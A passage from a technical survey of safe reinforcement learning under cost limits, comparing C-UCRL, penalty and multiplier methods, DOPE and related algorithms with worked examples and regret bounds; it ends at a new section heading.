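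2. Mix the best policy with the safe arm, giving the best policy the largest share η that passes the test. Solving for η as in the mixtures of the previous section shows that η is at least slack / (slack + 2W).
3. An estimated reward can be one width too low, and the program adds b widths. The best policy's optimistic reward is therefore at least J(π̄) + (b − 1)W. The safe arm adds at least zero, so the mixture's optimistic reward is at least η·[ J(π̄) + (b − 1)W ].
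4. This is at least J(π̄) if (b − 1)·slack ≥ 2·J(π̄). Since no average reward is above 1, b = 1 + 2/slack is enough.

The mixture is feasible for the program, so the policy the program selects has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, and therefore at least J(π̄). The agent's loss in a round is then at most the gap between the optimistic and true rewards of the policy it runs. That gap is at most (b + 1) times the policy's weighted width. The sum of these widths is of order √(AT), where A is the number of arms, and the random choice of arms adds a term of order √T. The regret is therefore of order √(AT)/slack, ignoring logarithmic factors.

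In the three-arm bandit, the slack is 0.2, so b = 11. The uncertain arm's optimistic reward rises from 0.8 to 2.8. Pulling it 40% of the time now looks worth 1.12, compared with 0.333 for the familiar arm, so the agent tries it. The policy remains safe because the cost limit in the program hasn't changed.

Such a large bonus also makes the agent try bad arms for longer. If the uncertain arm's mean reward were only 0.1, the agent would prefer it to the familiar arm until its width fell below about 0.043, which takes about 8,000 pulls when L is around 30. With the ordinary bonus and exact estimates, the agent would never pull the uncertain arm.

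The paper contains two small errors, neither of which changes the rate. The main text's condition on b would allow 1 + 1/slack, but the appendix proof requires 1 + 2/slack, the value the algorithm uses. The theorem's final factor is b, but the proof gives b + 1.

C-UCRL could use the same bonus, but it would have to stop capping optimistic rewards at 1. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 1 and a mean cost of exactly d, while the safe arm has a mean reward of 0. Any uncertainty about the best arm's cost keeps that arm's share of the mixture, η, below 1. With the cap, the mixture's optimistic reward would be at most η, which is below J(π̄) = 1.

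With several states, the four steps work for time shares as they do for arms. The baseline replaces the safe arm, and the slack is the gap between the limit and the baseline's pessimistic cost, or its true cost if the agent knows it. A full proof would also have to bound the difference between the program's time shares and the agent's actual visits, which match only once a policy has settled. Like the safety proof, it would have to assume that each policy settles into a single group of states.

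### How the slack affects the price

The bonus is large because step 3 counts the safe arm's reward as zero. If the agent knows that its baseline earns J(π₀), the same calculation gives b = 1 + 2α/slack. When the best policy uses the whole limit, this becomes 1 + 2α/β, and the ratio from Zheng and Ratliff's lemma appears again. In the three-state example, b would be 5, compared with about 15 for 1 + 2/slack.

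An agent doesn't know α, because it doesn't know what the best policy earns, but it can use the highest possible reward in place of the best policy's reward. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) do this and replace the factor 1/slack in the regret with (1 − r₀)/slack, where r₀ is the safe arm's mean reward. The baseline here earns 0.12 and has a slack of 0.14, so the factor falls only from 7.1 to 6.3. A baseline that earned 0.9 with the same slack would lower it to 0.7.

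If the safe arm's cost is unknown, the algorithm in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* first estimates the slack to within a factor of 2. With high probability, this takes between 8 and 32 times log(1/δ)/slack² pulls. In a four-arm simulation in the same paper, where the safe arm had no cost, regret grew as the researchers lowered the limit and therefore the slack.

Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. The paper proves that for every algorithm there is a bandit with at least four arms on which the algorithm's regret exceeds both √((A − 1)T)/27 and 1/(6·slack²), if T is large enough. The second bound comes from two bandits that differ only in whether one arm's cost is slightly above or slightly below the limit. To tell them apart, the agent has to pull that arm about 1/(4·slack²) times, and it loses reward by doing so. This bound is only about 9 for a slack of 0.14, but about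 1,700 for 0.01.

These lower bounds leave open whether the factor 1/slack in front of √T is necessary. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* answers this for an episodic problem in which the rewards may change arbitrarily. What matters in the long run is the largest slack that any policy has, not the slack of the baseline. The paper's algorithm first uses the baseline to search safely for a policy with at least half of that largest slack, and then uses the policy it finds as its new baseline. Its regret is of order

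√T / (largest slack) + 1 / (slack of the baseline × largest slack)

and the paper proves that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

In the three-state example with the limit lowered to 0.07, the baseline has a slack of 0.01, while the policy of always staying put has a slack of 0.07. Using that policy as the baseline would reduce the factor in front of √T from 100 to about 14. Staying put earns no reward, but it leaves more room in each mixture for policies that the agent hasn't yet shown to be safe.

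## A cost limit compared with a cost penalty, in the experiments

A simpler way to make an agent avoid costs is to subtract them from its reward. The designer chooses a weight λ and trains the agent with an ordinary algorithm on the reward r − λc. A policy's average score is then J(π) − λC(π). The limit d doesn't appear in this score, so the designer has to find a λ for which the best-scoring policy meets the limit.

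Zheng and Ratliff compare C-UCRL with a learner of this kind, which they call risk-sensitive UCRL2 (RS-UCRL2). It also knows the transitions and alternates between the baseline and learned policies on the same schedule. It differs only in its program. For every state-action pair, RS-UCRL2 averages the observed values of r − λc and adds the confidence width from UCRL2. It then maximises the result over all balanced tables of time shares, without a cost limit. Adding the width makes the agent optimistic about costs as well as rewards.

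### The three-state experiment

The main experiment uses the three-state example with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Zheng and Ratliff varied λ from about 1.6 to 2.4 and measured how often RS-UCRL2 violated the limit in 30 training episodes. They also plotted regret and average cost over about 300,000 steps for λ = 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1.

At λ = 1.9, RS-UCRL2 learned to navigate in every state, as if there were no limit. At λ = 2.1, it learned to stay in one state forever and earn nothing. C-UCRL's policy approached the randomised optimum without violating the limit during learning.

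Zheng and Ratliff don't derive the point at which the penalised learner switches, but it follows from the example's numbers. If each move takes up a share f of the time, the average reward is 1.8 f and the average cost is 0.9 f, so the score is

J(π) − λC(π) = (1.8 − 0.9λ) · f

The sign of the bracket determines the best policy. It changes at λ = 1.8/0.9 = 2, the exchange rate between reward and cost.

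| λ | Score | Best policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.09 f | Always navigate | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | All policies tie | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 2.1 | −0.09 f | Never navigate | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ makes the optimal policy, f = 2/9, the only best choice. At λ = 2 all policies are equally good, including those that exceed the limit.

This holds beyond the example. For every λ, some deterministic policy is optimal, so if the best policy under the cost limit has to randomise, it can never be the only one with the top score. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected result, but only picking uniformly leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex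 MDPs*, state more generally that fixed reward functions can't express the goals of a class of problems that includes CMDPs.

The right λ does give the value of the best policy within the limit. At λ = 2, the penalised score plus λd is 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for every policy, which is what that best policy earns. Because every policy has the same score, the agent can't use the score to find the best one.

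### Checking the plots

In this example, every policy's average reward is twice its average cost. The regret per step is therefore

0.4 − J(π) = 2 · (0.2 − C(π))

Regret is negative exactly when the policy exceeds the limit. This explains why Zheng and Ratliff found negative regret at λ = 1.9.

An agent that stood still for all 300,000 steps would have a regret of 0.4 × 300,000 = 120,000, the highest label on the regret axis of the paper's plot. The actual regret at λ = 2.1 was probably lower, because an optimistic agent takes a long time to distinguish a score of −0.03 per step from zero.

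Zheng and Ratliff don't give the value of h for this experiment. If the 300,000 steps consisted of 30 episodes, h was about 645. With exact estimates and the printed confidence width, the agent at λ = 2.1 would still navigate in 8 of its 29 learned phases, which make up about a fifth of all steps. Its average cost would be about 0.06 and its regret about 84,000. At λ = 1.9, it would stay put for about a fifth of the steps, with an average cost of about 0.23. The labels on the published cost axis run from 0.05 to 0.25, which fits these averages better than averages of 0 and 0.3.

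The same calculation shows that a λ above 2 doesn't make learning safe. In each of those 8 phases, the agent runs the policy that always navigates, with an average cost of 0.3. It chooses this policy because it has moved less often than it has stayed put, so the moves have larger confidence widths, which raise their scores more. At λ = 2, the choice depends only on the widths, so the agent evens out its visits, navigates about half of the time, and has an average cost of about 0.15.

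C-UCRL is also still below the optimum after 300,000 steps. Under the same assumptions, its last policy would earn about 0.36 per step instead of 0.4, because its cost intervals are still about 0.02 wide.

### The bandit and the grid worlds

In the two-armed bandit, Zheng and Ratliff report that the average share of pulls for the high-cost arm never exceeds 0.75, its share under the best policy. The cost rises with this share and reaches the limit at 0.75, so the average cost stayed within the limit. They report no results for a penalised learner on this problem.

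The first grid world is a crude model of the Mars rover. The agent starts at an origin, earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a destination, and then returns to the origin. Steep cells have high mean costs, and the cost limit restricts how often the agent enters them.

The agent would always take the route that starts north if there were no cost limit, but under the limit the best policy sometimes takes the route that starts west. RS-UCRL2 learned to take only one of these routes, so it either violated the limit or had a large regret, depending on λ. C-UCRL converged to the optimal mixture of the two.

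In a larger grid world, some cells have a mean cost of 1 and the rest have no cost. Here RS-UCRL2 learned a policy within the cost limit when λ was high enough, but its regret was much larger than C-UCRL's.

The size of such a loss can be estimated in general. Let λ* be the multiplier at which the best policy within the limit ties for the top score, and suppose this policy uses the whole limit. Any other policy π has at most the same score, so

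J(π̄) − J(π) ≥ λ* · (d − C(π))

The right side is the unused part of the limit, converted into reward. When λ is only slightly above λ*, the penalised policy is still tied for optimal at λ*, so the two sides are equal. In the three-state example, this gives 2 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.4, which is the entire reward.

The example is an extreme case because the only deterministic policies within the limit earn nothing. In a larger environment, there may be a deterministic policy whose average cost is just below the limit, and using a well-chosen λ would then lose little reward. The larger grid world shows that the loss can still be substantial, but we can't tell from one grid with one limit how common this is.

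### Finding the right price

The exchange rate of 2 depends on the mean rewards and costs, which the agent has to learn, so a designer would already have to know them to choose λ in advance. Trying several values instead would mean running policies that exceed the limit whenever λ was too low.

The appropriate range for the multiplier also differs between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75% of its level without a penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

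### How much evidence the simulations provide

The algebra above for the three-state example proves that a fixed penalty can't always replace a limit. The simulations show that a learner with noisy data also runs into this problem, and that C-UCRL can work with far shorter baseline phases than the corrected regret theorem requires.

The experiments are weak evidence for the safety guarantee. Zheng and Ratliff don't state how many runs their curves are based on. An algorithm that failed in 10% of runs would still have a 90% chance of passing a single run. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more at the 95% confidence level would take 29 runs without a violation. A plot of average cost can also hide individual policies above the limit. A proper test would compute C(πₜ) for every policy, which is easy in a simulation with known means.

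Zheng and Ratliff think C-UCRL probably needs many more samples than methods that may violate the limit while exploring. Their experiments can't measure this difference, because the only competitor has a fixed λ and can't represent the optimal policy in most of these environments. A stronger competitor would adjust λ as it learned.

### Adjusting λ during learning

The multiplier methods mentioned earlier do this after every episode k:

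λₖ₊₁ = [ λₖ + η · (C(πₖ) − d) ]₊

where η is a step size. In the three-state example with η = 0.1, an episode of navigating raises λ by 0.01 and an episode of staying put lowers it by 0.02. Suppose the agent knows the mean rewards and costs and λ is 1.985. The agent navigates, which raises λ to 1.995. It navigates again, λ rises to 2.005, and the agent now stays put, which brings λ back to 1.985. The cycle then repeats.

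The agent navigates in two episodes out of three. Its average reward is 0.4 and its average cost is 0.2, the same as under the best randomised policy. An adjustable penalty can therefore achieve these averages, which no fixed penalty can. But the agent exceeds the cost limit in two thirds of the episodes and receives no reward in the rest.

The start is worse if λ begins at 0, because the agent then navigates for about 200 episodes before λ reaches 2, exceeding the limit by 0.1 in each one. Later episodes do not offset this total excess of 20, because the excesses and shortfalls in the cycle around λ = 2 only cancel each other. If λ begins at 4, the agent instead stays put for the first 100 episodes.

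*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that this average behaviour holds generally, assuming that some policy meets every requirement with some margin and that each episode gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's averages. The agent then satisfies the requirements in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a single cost and its limit. In the example, B = 0.8 and η = 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.032 per step.

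In one example, an agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place. The best policy chooses each of the two available moves with equal probability in every state. With adjusted multipliers, the agent switches between policies that each fail a requirement, although the share of time it spends in each of the two regions averages exactly one third over all episodes.

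Since no single policy in the sequence is optimal, the designer can't stop the process and keep the last one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the agent keep updating the multipliers after training, so it keeps switching policies. They also note that averaging the policies recovers the optimum. This is difficult for neural networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour, but time shares are easy to average. Averaging the time shares of "always navigate" and "stay in state 1" with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives a policy that navigates with probability 2/5 in state 1 and always in the other states, which is one of the optimal solutions of the original linear program.

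The oscillation depends partly on how the agent updates its policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent changes both its policy and λ in small steps. The policy settles at the optimum when it changes more slowly than λ. When λ changes more slowly, which the post describes as the usual choice in the literature, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes.

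Müller and colleagues found in simulations that total hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes with ordinary multiplier methods, but not with their own damped version. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the regret guarantee to order √T, also without letting good episodes offset bad ones. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) belongs to a line of work on guarantees for the final policy instead of the average. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to update the multiplier with less oscillation, but tests it only in simulation.

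None of these results guarantees that the agent is δ-safe. The second algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* comes closest among the multiplier methods. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k in episode k, so λ rises faster at first and later episodes make up for the early excess. With high probability, the total soft violation stays below a constant however long the agent learns, and regret is of order √K.

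This algorithm needs to know the cost that some strictly safe policy could achieve, but not the policy itself, so it applies where C-UCRL can't start. However, it violates the limit in its first episodes. It also chooses a deterministic policy for every episode, so in a problem like the three-state example it would still have to alternate between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that gets no reward.

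## What knowing the transitions contributes

A C-UCRL agent knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate how often a policy would take each action in each state and reject a policy that is over the limit before running it. A multiplier method detects the violation by running the policy.

### What the agent doesn't have to estimate

In the robust linear program, the transition probabilities appear only in the flow-balance constraint. Because the agent knows them, the set of time-share tables that satisfy this constraint is fixed before the first step. Learning changes only the estimated rewards and costs, which multiply the time shares. The program can therefore use one pessimistic value for each cost in place of infinitely many possible values.

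Uncertain transitions don't allow this substitution, because flow balance is an equation and an error in either direction violates it. Suppose that "stay" in the three-state example sometimes slips and moves the agent to the next state, with a probability between 0 and 0.1 that may differ from state to state. The agent then leaves a state not only when it navigates but also on some of the steps on which it tries to stay. A table can balance for every possible set of slip probabilities only if the agent never tries to stay. That leaves "always navigate", whose average cost of 0.3 is over the limit, so a program that requires balance under every plausible model has no solution. Zheng and Ratliff acknowledge that their proof technique doesn't extend easily to unknown transitions and that other approaches may suit that case better.

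Known transitions also let the agent assess policies it has never tried. It can calculate a policy's time shares from the transition table, so it needs data only to estimate the mean costs, and it doesn't matter which policy collected the data. With 20 states and two actions, there are 40 state-action pairs but more than a million deterministic policies. Cost intervals for the 40 pairs bound the average cost of all these policies and every randomised one.

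Knowing the transitions also keeps the linear program small. It has one variable per state-action pair, or six in the example. A program that also optimizes over plausible transition tables needs one for every combination of state, action and next state, or 18. With 1,000 states and four actions, the first program has 4,000 variables and the second has 4 million, unless most transitions are known to be impossible, in which case the second needs fewer.

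Knowing the transitions also leaves much less to learn. With 1,000 states, four actions and one cost limit, there are 8,000 unknown reward and cost means, but 4 million transition probabilities. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes the opposite of C-UCRL, that the costs are known and the transitions are not. It argues that learning the transitions is so much harder that having to learn the costs as well would add little difficulty. If that is right, C-UCRL's assumption removes the harder part of the problem.

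### A slightly wrong map

Take the optimal policy that stays only in state 1, where the move costs 0.2, and navigates from there with probability 0.4. Its average cost is exactly 0.2. Now suppose that "stay" slips one time in ten, that a slip costs nothing, and that the agent's transition table omits slips.

The chance of leaving state 1 on any step is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 instead of 0.4. A lap takes 1/0.46 + 2 steps, or about 4.17 instead of 4.5. The cost of a lap falls slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.874, because the agent sometimes leaves state 1 by slipping. But because the laps are shorter, the average cost per step rises to 0.874/4.17, or about 0.209. The policy exceeds the limit even though the agent knows every cost exactly.

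The effect depends on where the policy stays:

| Where the policy stays | Average cost without slips | Average cost with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Only in state 1 (move costs 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.209 |
| Only in state 2 (move costs 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.213 |
| Only in state 3 (move costs 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| Equally in all three states | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All four policies are optimal solutions of the same linear program, so an agent that treats its transition table as correct has no basis for preferring the two that remain safe.

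More data doesn't correct the error in the transition table, because C-UCRL never updates the table. With cost widths of 0.05, the policy that stays only in state 1 navigates from there with probability 0.25. Its average cost with slips is about 0.168, which is still within the limit because the allowance for uncertain costs also covers the slips. As more data shrinks the cost intervals, that allowance shrinks too, and the agent moves closer to the limit and eventually exceeds it.

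The safety proof therefore doesn't cover the imperfectly modelled robot with which Zheng and Ratliff motivate their method.

The size of the error follows from an exact formula, which holds if the policy has a single recurrent class in the agent's model:

C_true(π) − C_model(π) = Σ y_true(s,a) · [ P_true(s'|s,a) − P_model(s'|s,a) ] · v(s')

The sum runs over all s, a and s'. Here v(s') is the extra total future cost, under the model, of starting in s' instead of some fixed reference state. In the example, the agent spends about 31% of its time trying to stay in state 1, slips on a tenth of these steps, and can expect 0.3 more in future costs from state 2 than from state 1. The product is 0.0094, the increase found above.

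Small errors in the transitions can have large effects if the agent recovers slowly. Suppose a robot waits at a safe spot at no cost, next to a pit where every step costs 1. Once in the pit, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out at each step. If the model leaves out a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of slipping into the pit, the predicted average cost is 0, but the robot spends half its time in the pit and the true average is 0.5. To keep the average cost within a limit of 0.2, the chance of slipping must be at most 1 in 4,000 per step.

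A designer who can bound the error could use the formula to repair C-UCRL. If at most a fraction η of the probability for each state-action pair is assigned to the wrong next states, the average cost rises by at most η times the largest difference between two values of v. The agent can compute v from its pessimistic costs, add this maximum increase to a policy's pessimistic average cost, and accept the policy only if the total is within the limit. For the policy that stays only in state 1, the largest difference is 0.4, so η = 0.1 requires adding 0.04.

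That is more than correcting this error requires. Lowering the chance of navigating from 0.4 to 0.36 keeps the average cost within 0.2 as long as the chance of a slip is at most 0.1. If "stay" never slips, the agent earns about 0.377 per step instead of 0.4.

### Choosing a policy and a model together

An agent that doesn't know the transitions can estimate them by counting. Its estimate P̂(s'|s,a) is the fraction of visits to the pair (s,a) where the next state was s'. The agent then puts an interval of half-width β(s,a,s') around each estimate.

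*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) applied this idea to average cost limits. Its algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, assumes known rewards. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses a table of time shares and a plausible transition table in one optimisation.

The obvious way to write this optimisation isn't linear, because flow balance multiplies the unknown probabilities by the unknown time shares. The remedy is to treat each product as a single variable. Let z(s,a,s') be the share of steps on which the agent is in s, takes action a and arrives in s'. The extended linear program then replaces the old flow-balance line with two lines:

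| Line | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flow balance | Σ z(s,a,s') over all a and s' = Σ z(s',a',s) over all s' and a', for every state s |
| Plausible transitions | (P̂ − β) · Σ z(s,a,x) ≤ z(s,a,s') ≤ (P̂ + β) · Σ z(s,a,x), with sums over all x, for every s, a and s' |

P̂ and β are constants when the agent solves the program, so both lines are linear. The solution contains both a model and a policy. Dividing z(s,a,s') by its sum over s' gives the model's transition probability, and dividing that sum by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

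This program is optimistic about the transitions because it picks the plausible model that allows the most reward. That is dangerous for an agent with a cost limit. Suppose that "stay" never slips in the three-state example, but the agent's intervals allow a slip chance of up to 0.1. The extended program then chooses a policy that stays only in state 3, and a model in which staying there slips as often as the interval allows. These imagined slips let the agent skip the move that costs 0.6. The program therefore lets the agent navigate from state 3 with probability 0.41 and computes an average cost of 0.2, but the true average cost is about 0.203.

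UCRL-CMDP allows such violations. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected lost reward and the expected excess over each cost limit grow no faster than about T^(2/3). They also show how to adjust the algorithm to keep the excess smaller for some costs than for others. The bound on lost reward is better than C-UCRL's T^(3/4), but UCRL-CMDP isn't δ-safe.

To make the extended program safe, the agent has to add a second penalty to each cost. The first penalty, the usual confidence width, covers errors in the cost itself. The second covers the difference between the chosen model and the true one. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, do this for episodes of H steps:

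pessimistic cost = ĉ(s,a) + w(s,a) + H · Σ β(s,a,s'), summed over all s'

The factor H appears because an unexpected transition can raise the cost of the rest of the episode by up to H. The differences in v play the same role in the average-cost formula.

A factor of H is enough, rather than 2H, because the chosen model and the true one both assign a total probability of 1. Whatever one model adds to some next states, it must take away from others, so only half of the total difference between the models can shift probability towards higher-cost states. This halving offsets the doubling that can occur when the two models lie on opposite sides of the estimate.

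### OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+

Three algorithms from 2021 to 2024 use this approach. All of them work in episodes of H steps, learn the rewards, costs and transitions, and need a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit. With high probability, every policy they run has an expected total cost per episode within the limit. They differ mainly in the size of the penalty for uncertain transitions. In the table, N is the number of visits to a state-action pair at a given step of the episode, and K is the number of episodes. The formulas omit constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

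| Algorithm | Penalty for uncertain transitions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H·S/√N | H³·√(S³AK) / slack |
| DOPE | H·√S/√N | H³·S·√(AK) / slack |
| DOPE+ | √(H·S)/√N | H^2.5·S·√(AK) / slack |

The linear program can be small even when the transitions are estimated. OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, puts the estimated transitions into the ordinary linear program as if they were exact and accounts for the estimation error only by adjusting the costs. The program therefore has one variable for each combination of state, action and step of the episode, with no additional variables for the next state.

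The drawback is that OptPess-LP uses a large penalty, multiplying the confidence width by 1 + H·S. With three states, two actions, H = 6, δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this factor is 19. The agent then needs about 213,000 visits to one pair at a given step of the episode before the width for that pair falls to 0.2, whereas it would need about 590 without the factor.

DOPE reduces the penalty by using empirical Bernstein intervals for the transitions, which need far fewer visits when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. If an action has always led to the same state, the interval for that transition shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. In the same setting, it reaches a half-width of 0.01 after about 9,500 visits, compared with about 220,000 for a transition that happens half of the time.

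DOPE uses an enlarged reward bonus like the one for bandits discussed earlier. Unlike OptPess-LP, it also optimises over plausible models in the extended program. Bura and colleagues argue that this second kind of optimism offsets the discouraging effect of the pessimistic costs.

The experiments compared DOPE with OptPess-LP on a three-state ring with H = 6 and on a media-streaming problem, where a device must keep its buffer from running empty but can use a fast connection in at most half of the steps on average. (As printed, the ring problem is trivial because moving on has neither a cost nor an objective value to minimise, so the objective there must be a reward.) Both algorithms stayed within the limit, but OptPess-LP ran its baseline for so long that its regret kept growing in proportion to time, while DOPE switched to better policies much sooner.

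Each curve averages 20 runs, fewer than the 29 violation-free runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 10%. The researchers computed the baselines from the true model, so the experiments don't show how to find one in practice.

DOPE runs the baseline for on the order of S²AH⁴/slack² episodes before its program is sure to have a solution, where the slack is per episode. Converted to steps and slack per step, this is S²AH³/slack². The corresponding warm-up for C-UCRL is at most of order SA/slack², which is shorter by a factor of S·H³, or 648 with three states and H = 6. These are upper bounds without constants, and the settings differ, since DOPE also allows the transitions to change from one step of an episode to the next. Even so, the comparison indicates how much shorter the warm-up can be when the agent is given the correct transitions.

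DOPE+, introduced by Yu, Lee and colleagues in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), improves on DOPE's dependence on H. DOPE allows for the worst case at every step, where the remaining cost differs by as much as H between possible next states, but this can't happen at all H steps. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the variances from the individual steps add up to no more than that. The average variance per step is therefore at most H, which corresponds to a typical difference of √H instead of H.

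When the slack is proportional to H, the regret bound becomes H^1.5·S·√(AK). This exceeds the lower bound for learning without a cost limit by only √S and logarithmic factors.

For small problems, the constants cancel this gain. The main term of the new penalty has the coefficient 8√H, compared with 2H in the paper's version of DOPE, so it is smaller only if H is above 16. Another term shrinks as 1/N but has a factor of 10,000·H²S². With three states, H = 6 and a million episodes, this term alone adds more than 1,250 to the cost of each step, when the true cost is at most 1. With the printed constants, the program would never have a solution, and the agent would run the baseline throughout.

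The same paper found a small mistake in DOPE. Bura and colleagues assume that once the baseline passes the pessimistic test, it will keep passing, which requires that the penalties never rise. But when an action leads to a state for the first time, the observed variance of that transition rises, and its interval can widen. The paper fixes this with a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits. Zheng and Ratliff made a similar mistake when they claimed that C-UCRL's baseline keeps passing.

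### Results from 2026

Recent work relaxes different parts of this setting. In the table, ε is the permitted loss of reward, ζ and ρ both denote the largest slack of any policy, and d₀ is the known slack of the baseline. T is the number of steps in average-reward problems and the number of episodes in the last row. The bounds omit constants and logarithms, and the last two also omit problem size.

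| Result | Setting | Violations | Bound | Assumed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, relaxed | Episodic | Final policy exceeds the limit by at most ε | SAH³/ε² episodes | Rewards and costs |
| Liu and colleagues, strict | Episodic | None by the final policy | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes | Rewards, costs and ζ |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | Average reward, weakly communicating | Soft total of order T^(2/3) | Regret T^(2/3) | Rewards, costs and a slack that some policy achieves |
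| MA-OPS | Episodic, arbitrarily changing rewards | None in any episode | Regret √T/ρ + 1/(d₀ρ) | A safe baseline and upper bounds on its costs |

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a good policy. If the policy may exceed the cost limit by ε, the number matches the lower bound for problems without a cost limit. If the policy must stay within the limit, the agent needs (H/ζ)² times as many episodes, where H is the episode length and ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. In a six-step version of the three-state example, the limit is 1.2 per episode and staying put has zero cost, so ζ = 1.2 and the factor is 25. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 130,000 episodes when the policy may exceed the limit and 3.2 million when it may not.

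Because Liu and colleagues assume known rewards and costs, the agent uses all of these episodes to learn the transitions. If it also knew the transitions, it could solve the linear program immediately. Their strict guarantee applies only to the returned policy. While learning, the agent uses the low ends of its cost estimates, so it can exceed the cost limit.

For average-reward problems, the difficulty depends on how well the states are connected. A process is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) notes that learning requires this condition even without a cost limit. If the condition fails, an agent may enter a bad region it can't leave, which it could have recognised in advance if it had known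 the transitions.

In their 2026 paper on this class, Yu and colleagues report that earlier work achieved a rate of √T when every policy keeps visiting every state, but that a practical algorithm achieved only T^(2/3) for weakly communicating problems with a finite table of states. Their algorithm, which treats the endless process as a series of episodes and adjusts a multiplier, extends the T^(2/3) rate to problems where the transitions depend linearly on known features, improving on T^(3/4).

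To justify the multiplier, they prove that some value of it always gives the same optimum as the cost limit, as λ = 2 does in the three-state example. The proof is difficult because the set of tables that stationary policies can achieve may not be convex. They leave open whether the result holds when the process has separate groups of states with no way to move between them.

Only MA-OPS, the algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, keeps every episode within the limit. It doesn't need the baseline's exact cost, which the main theorems for OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ assume is known.

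MA-OPS bounds a policy's cost by multiplying each state-action pair's pessimistic cost by the highest probability of visiting that pair under any plausible model. The highest probabilities for different pairs may come from different models, so their sum can exceed the number of steps in an episode. With exact transitions, there is only one model and this excess disappears. The bound is then the pessimistic cost from C-UCRL's program, applied to an episode.

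### When the assumption is reasonable

Knowing the transitions exactly is most plausible in systems people have designed. The rules of a game or the routing plan of an automated warehouse specify what each action does. Costs such as the wear on a machine or the annoyance a notification causes can still be unknown.

Queues are another case where the transitions can be known. In the streaming problem of Bura and colleagues, the buffer holds up to 20 packets and the device chooses between two connections. The transition table has 21 × 2 × 21 = 882 entries, but they all follow from three probabilities, one for each connection delivering a packet and one for the device playing a packet. An operator who has measured these rates for months knows the transitions almost exactly. However, the operator also knows the cost, which is the use of the fast connection, and can solve the ordinary linear program.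 C-UCRL would be useful only if some other cost or reward were unknown, such as the number of viewers who leave when playback stops.

If a simulator models both the movement and the hazards correctly, the designer can try unsafe policies in it without harm. C-UCRL can help when the simulator models the movement correctly but contains no information about the costs. Bura and colleagues caution that a policy is only as good as its training environment, and this also applies to a transition table taken from a simulator.

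The assumption that transitions are known is least reasonable when the same unknown feature determines both the costs and the transitions. In Zheng and Ratliff's Mars rover example, steep slopes have a high cost because the rover may slip on them, so if the locations of the slopes are unknown, the transition probabilities there are unknown too. Similarly, a patient's unknown reaction to a drug can determine both the side effects and the next stage of the illness.

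Sometimes the agent needs to know only part of the model. AlwaysSafe, one of the algorithms that Bura and colleagues tested, applies when the features that matter for safety can be separated from the rest. That separation makes a safe baseline easy to find. AlwaysSafe had no violations in their ring problem, but it has no regret guarantee.

The agent can check the transition table with little extra work, whatever the table's source, because it already records every state it visits. In the three-state example, the 4,280-step warm-up includes about 1,140 attempts to stay in each state. If "stay" slipped one time in ten, the agent would almost certainly see a slip in its first hundred attempts. If it saw none in 1,140, it could rule out a slip chance above about 0.26% in that state with 95% confidence. A slip chance that small would raise the average cost of the policy that stays only in state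 1 by less than 0.0003.

The robot beside the pit needs a longer test. To rule out a chance of slipping above 1 in 4,000 with the same confidence, it would have to wait at the safe spot for about 12,000 steps without slipping. A single slip would put it in the pit for 1,000 steps on average.

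## Computation compared with sampling-based methods

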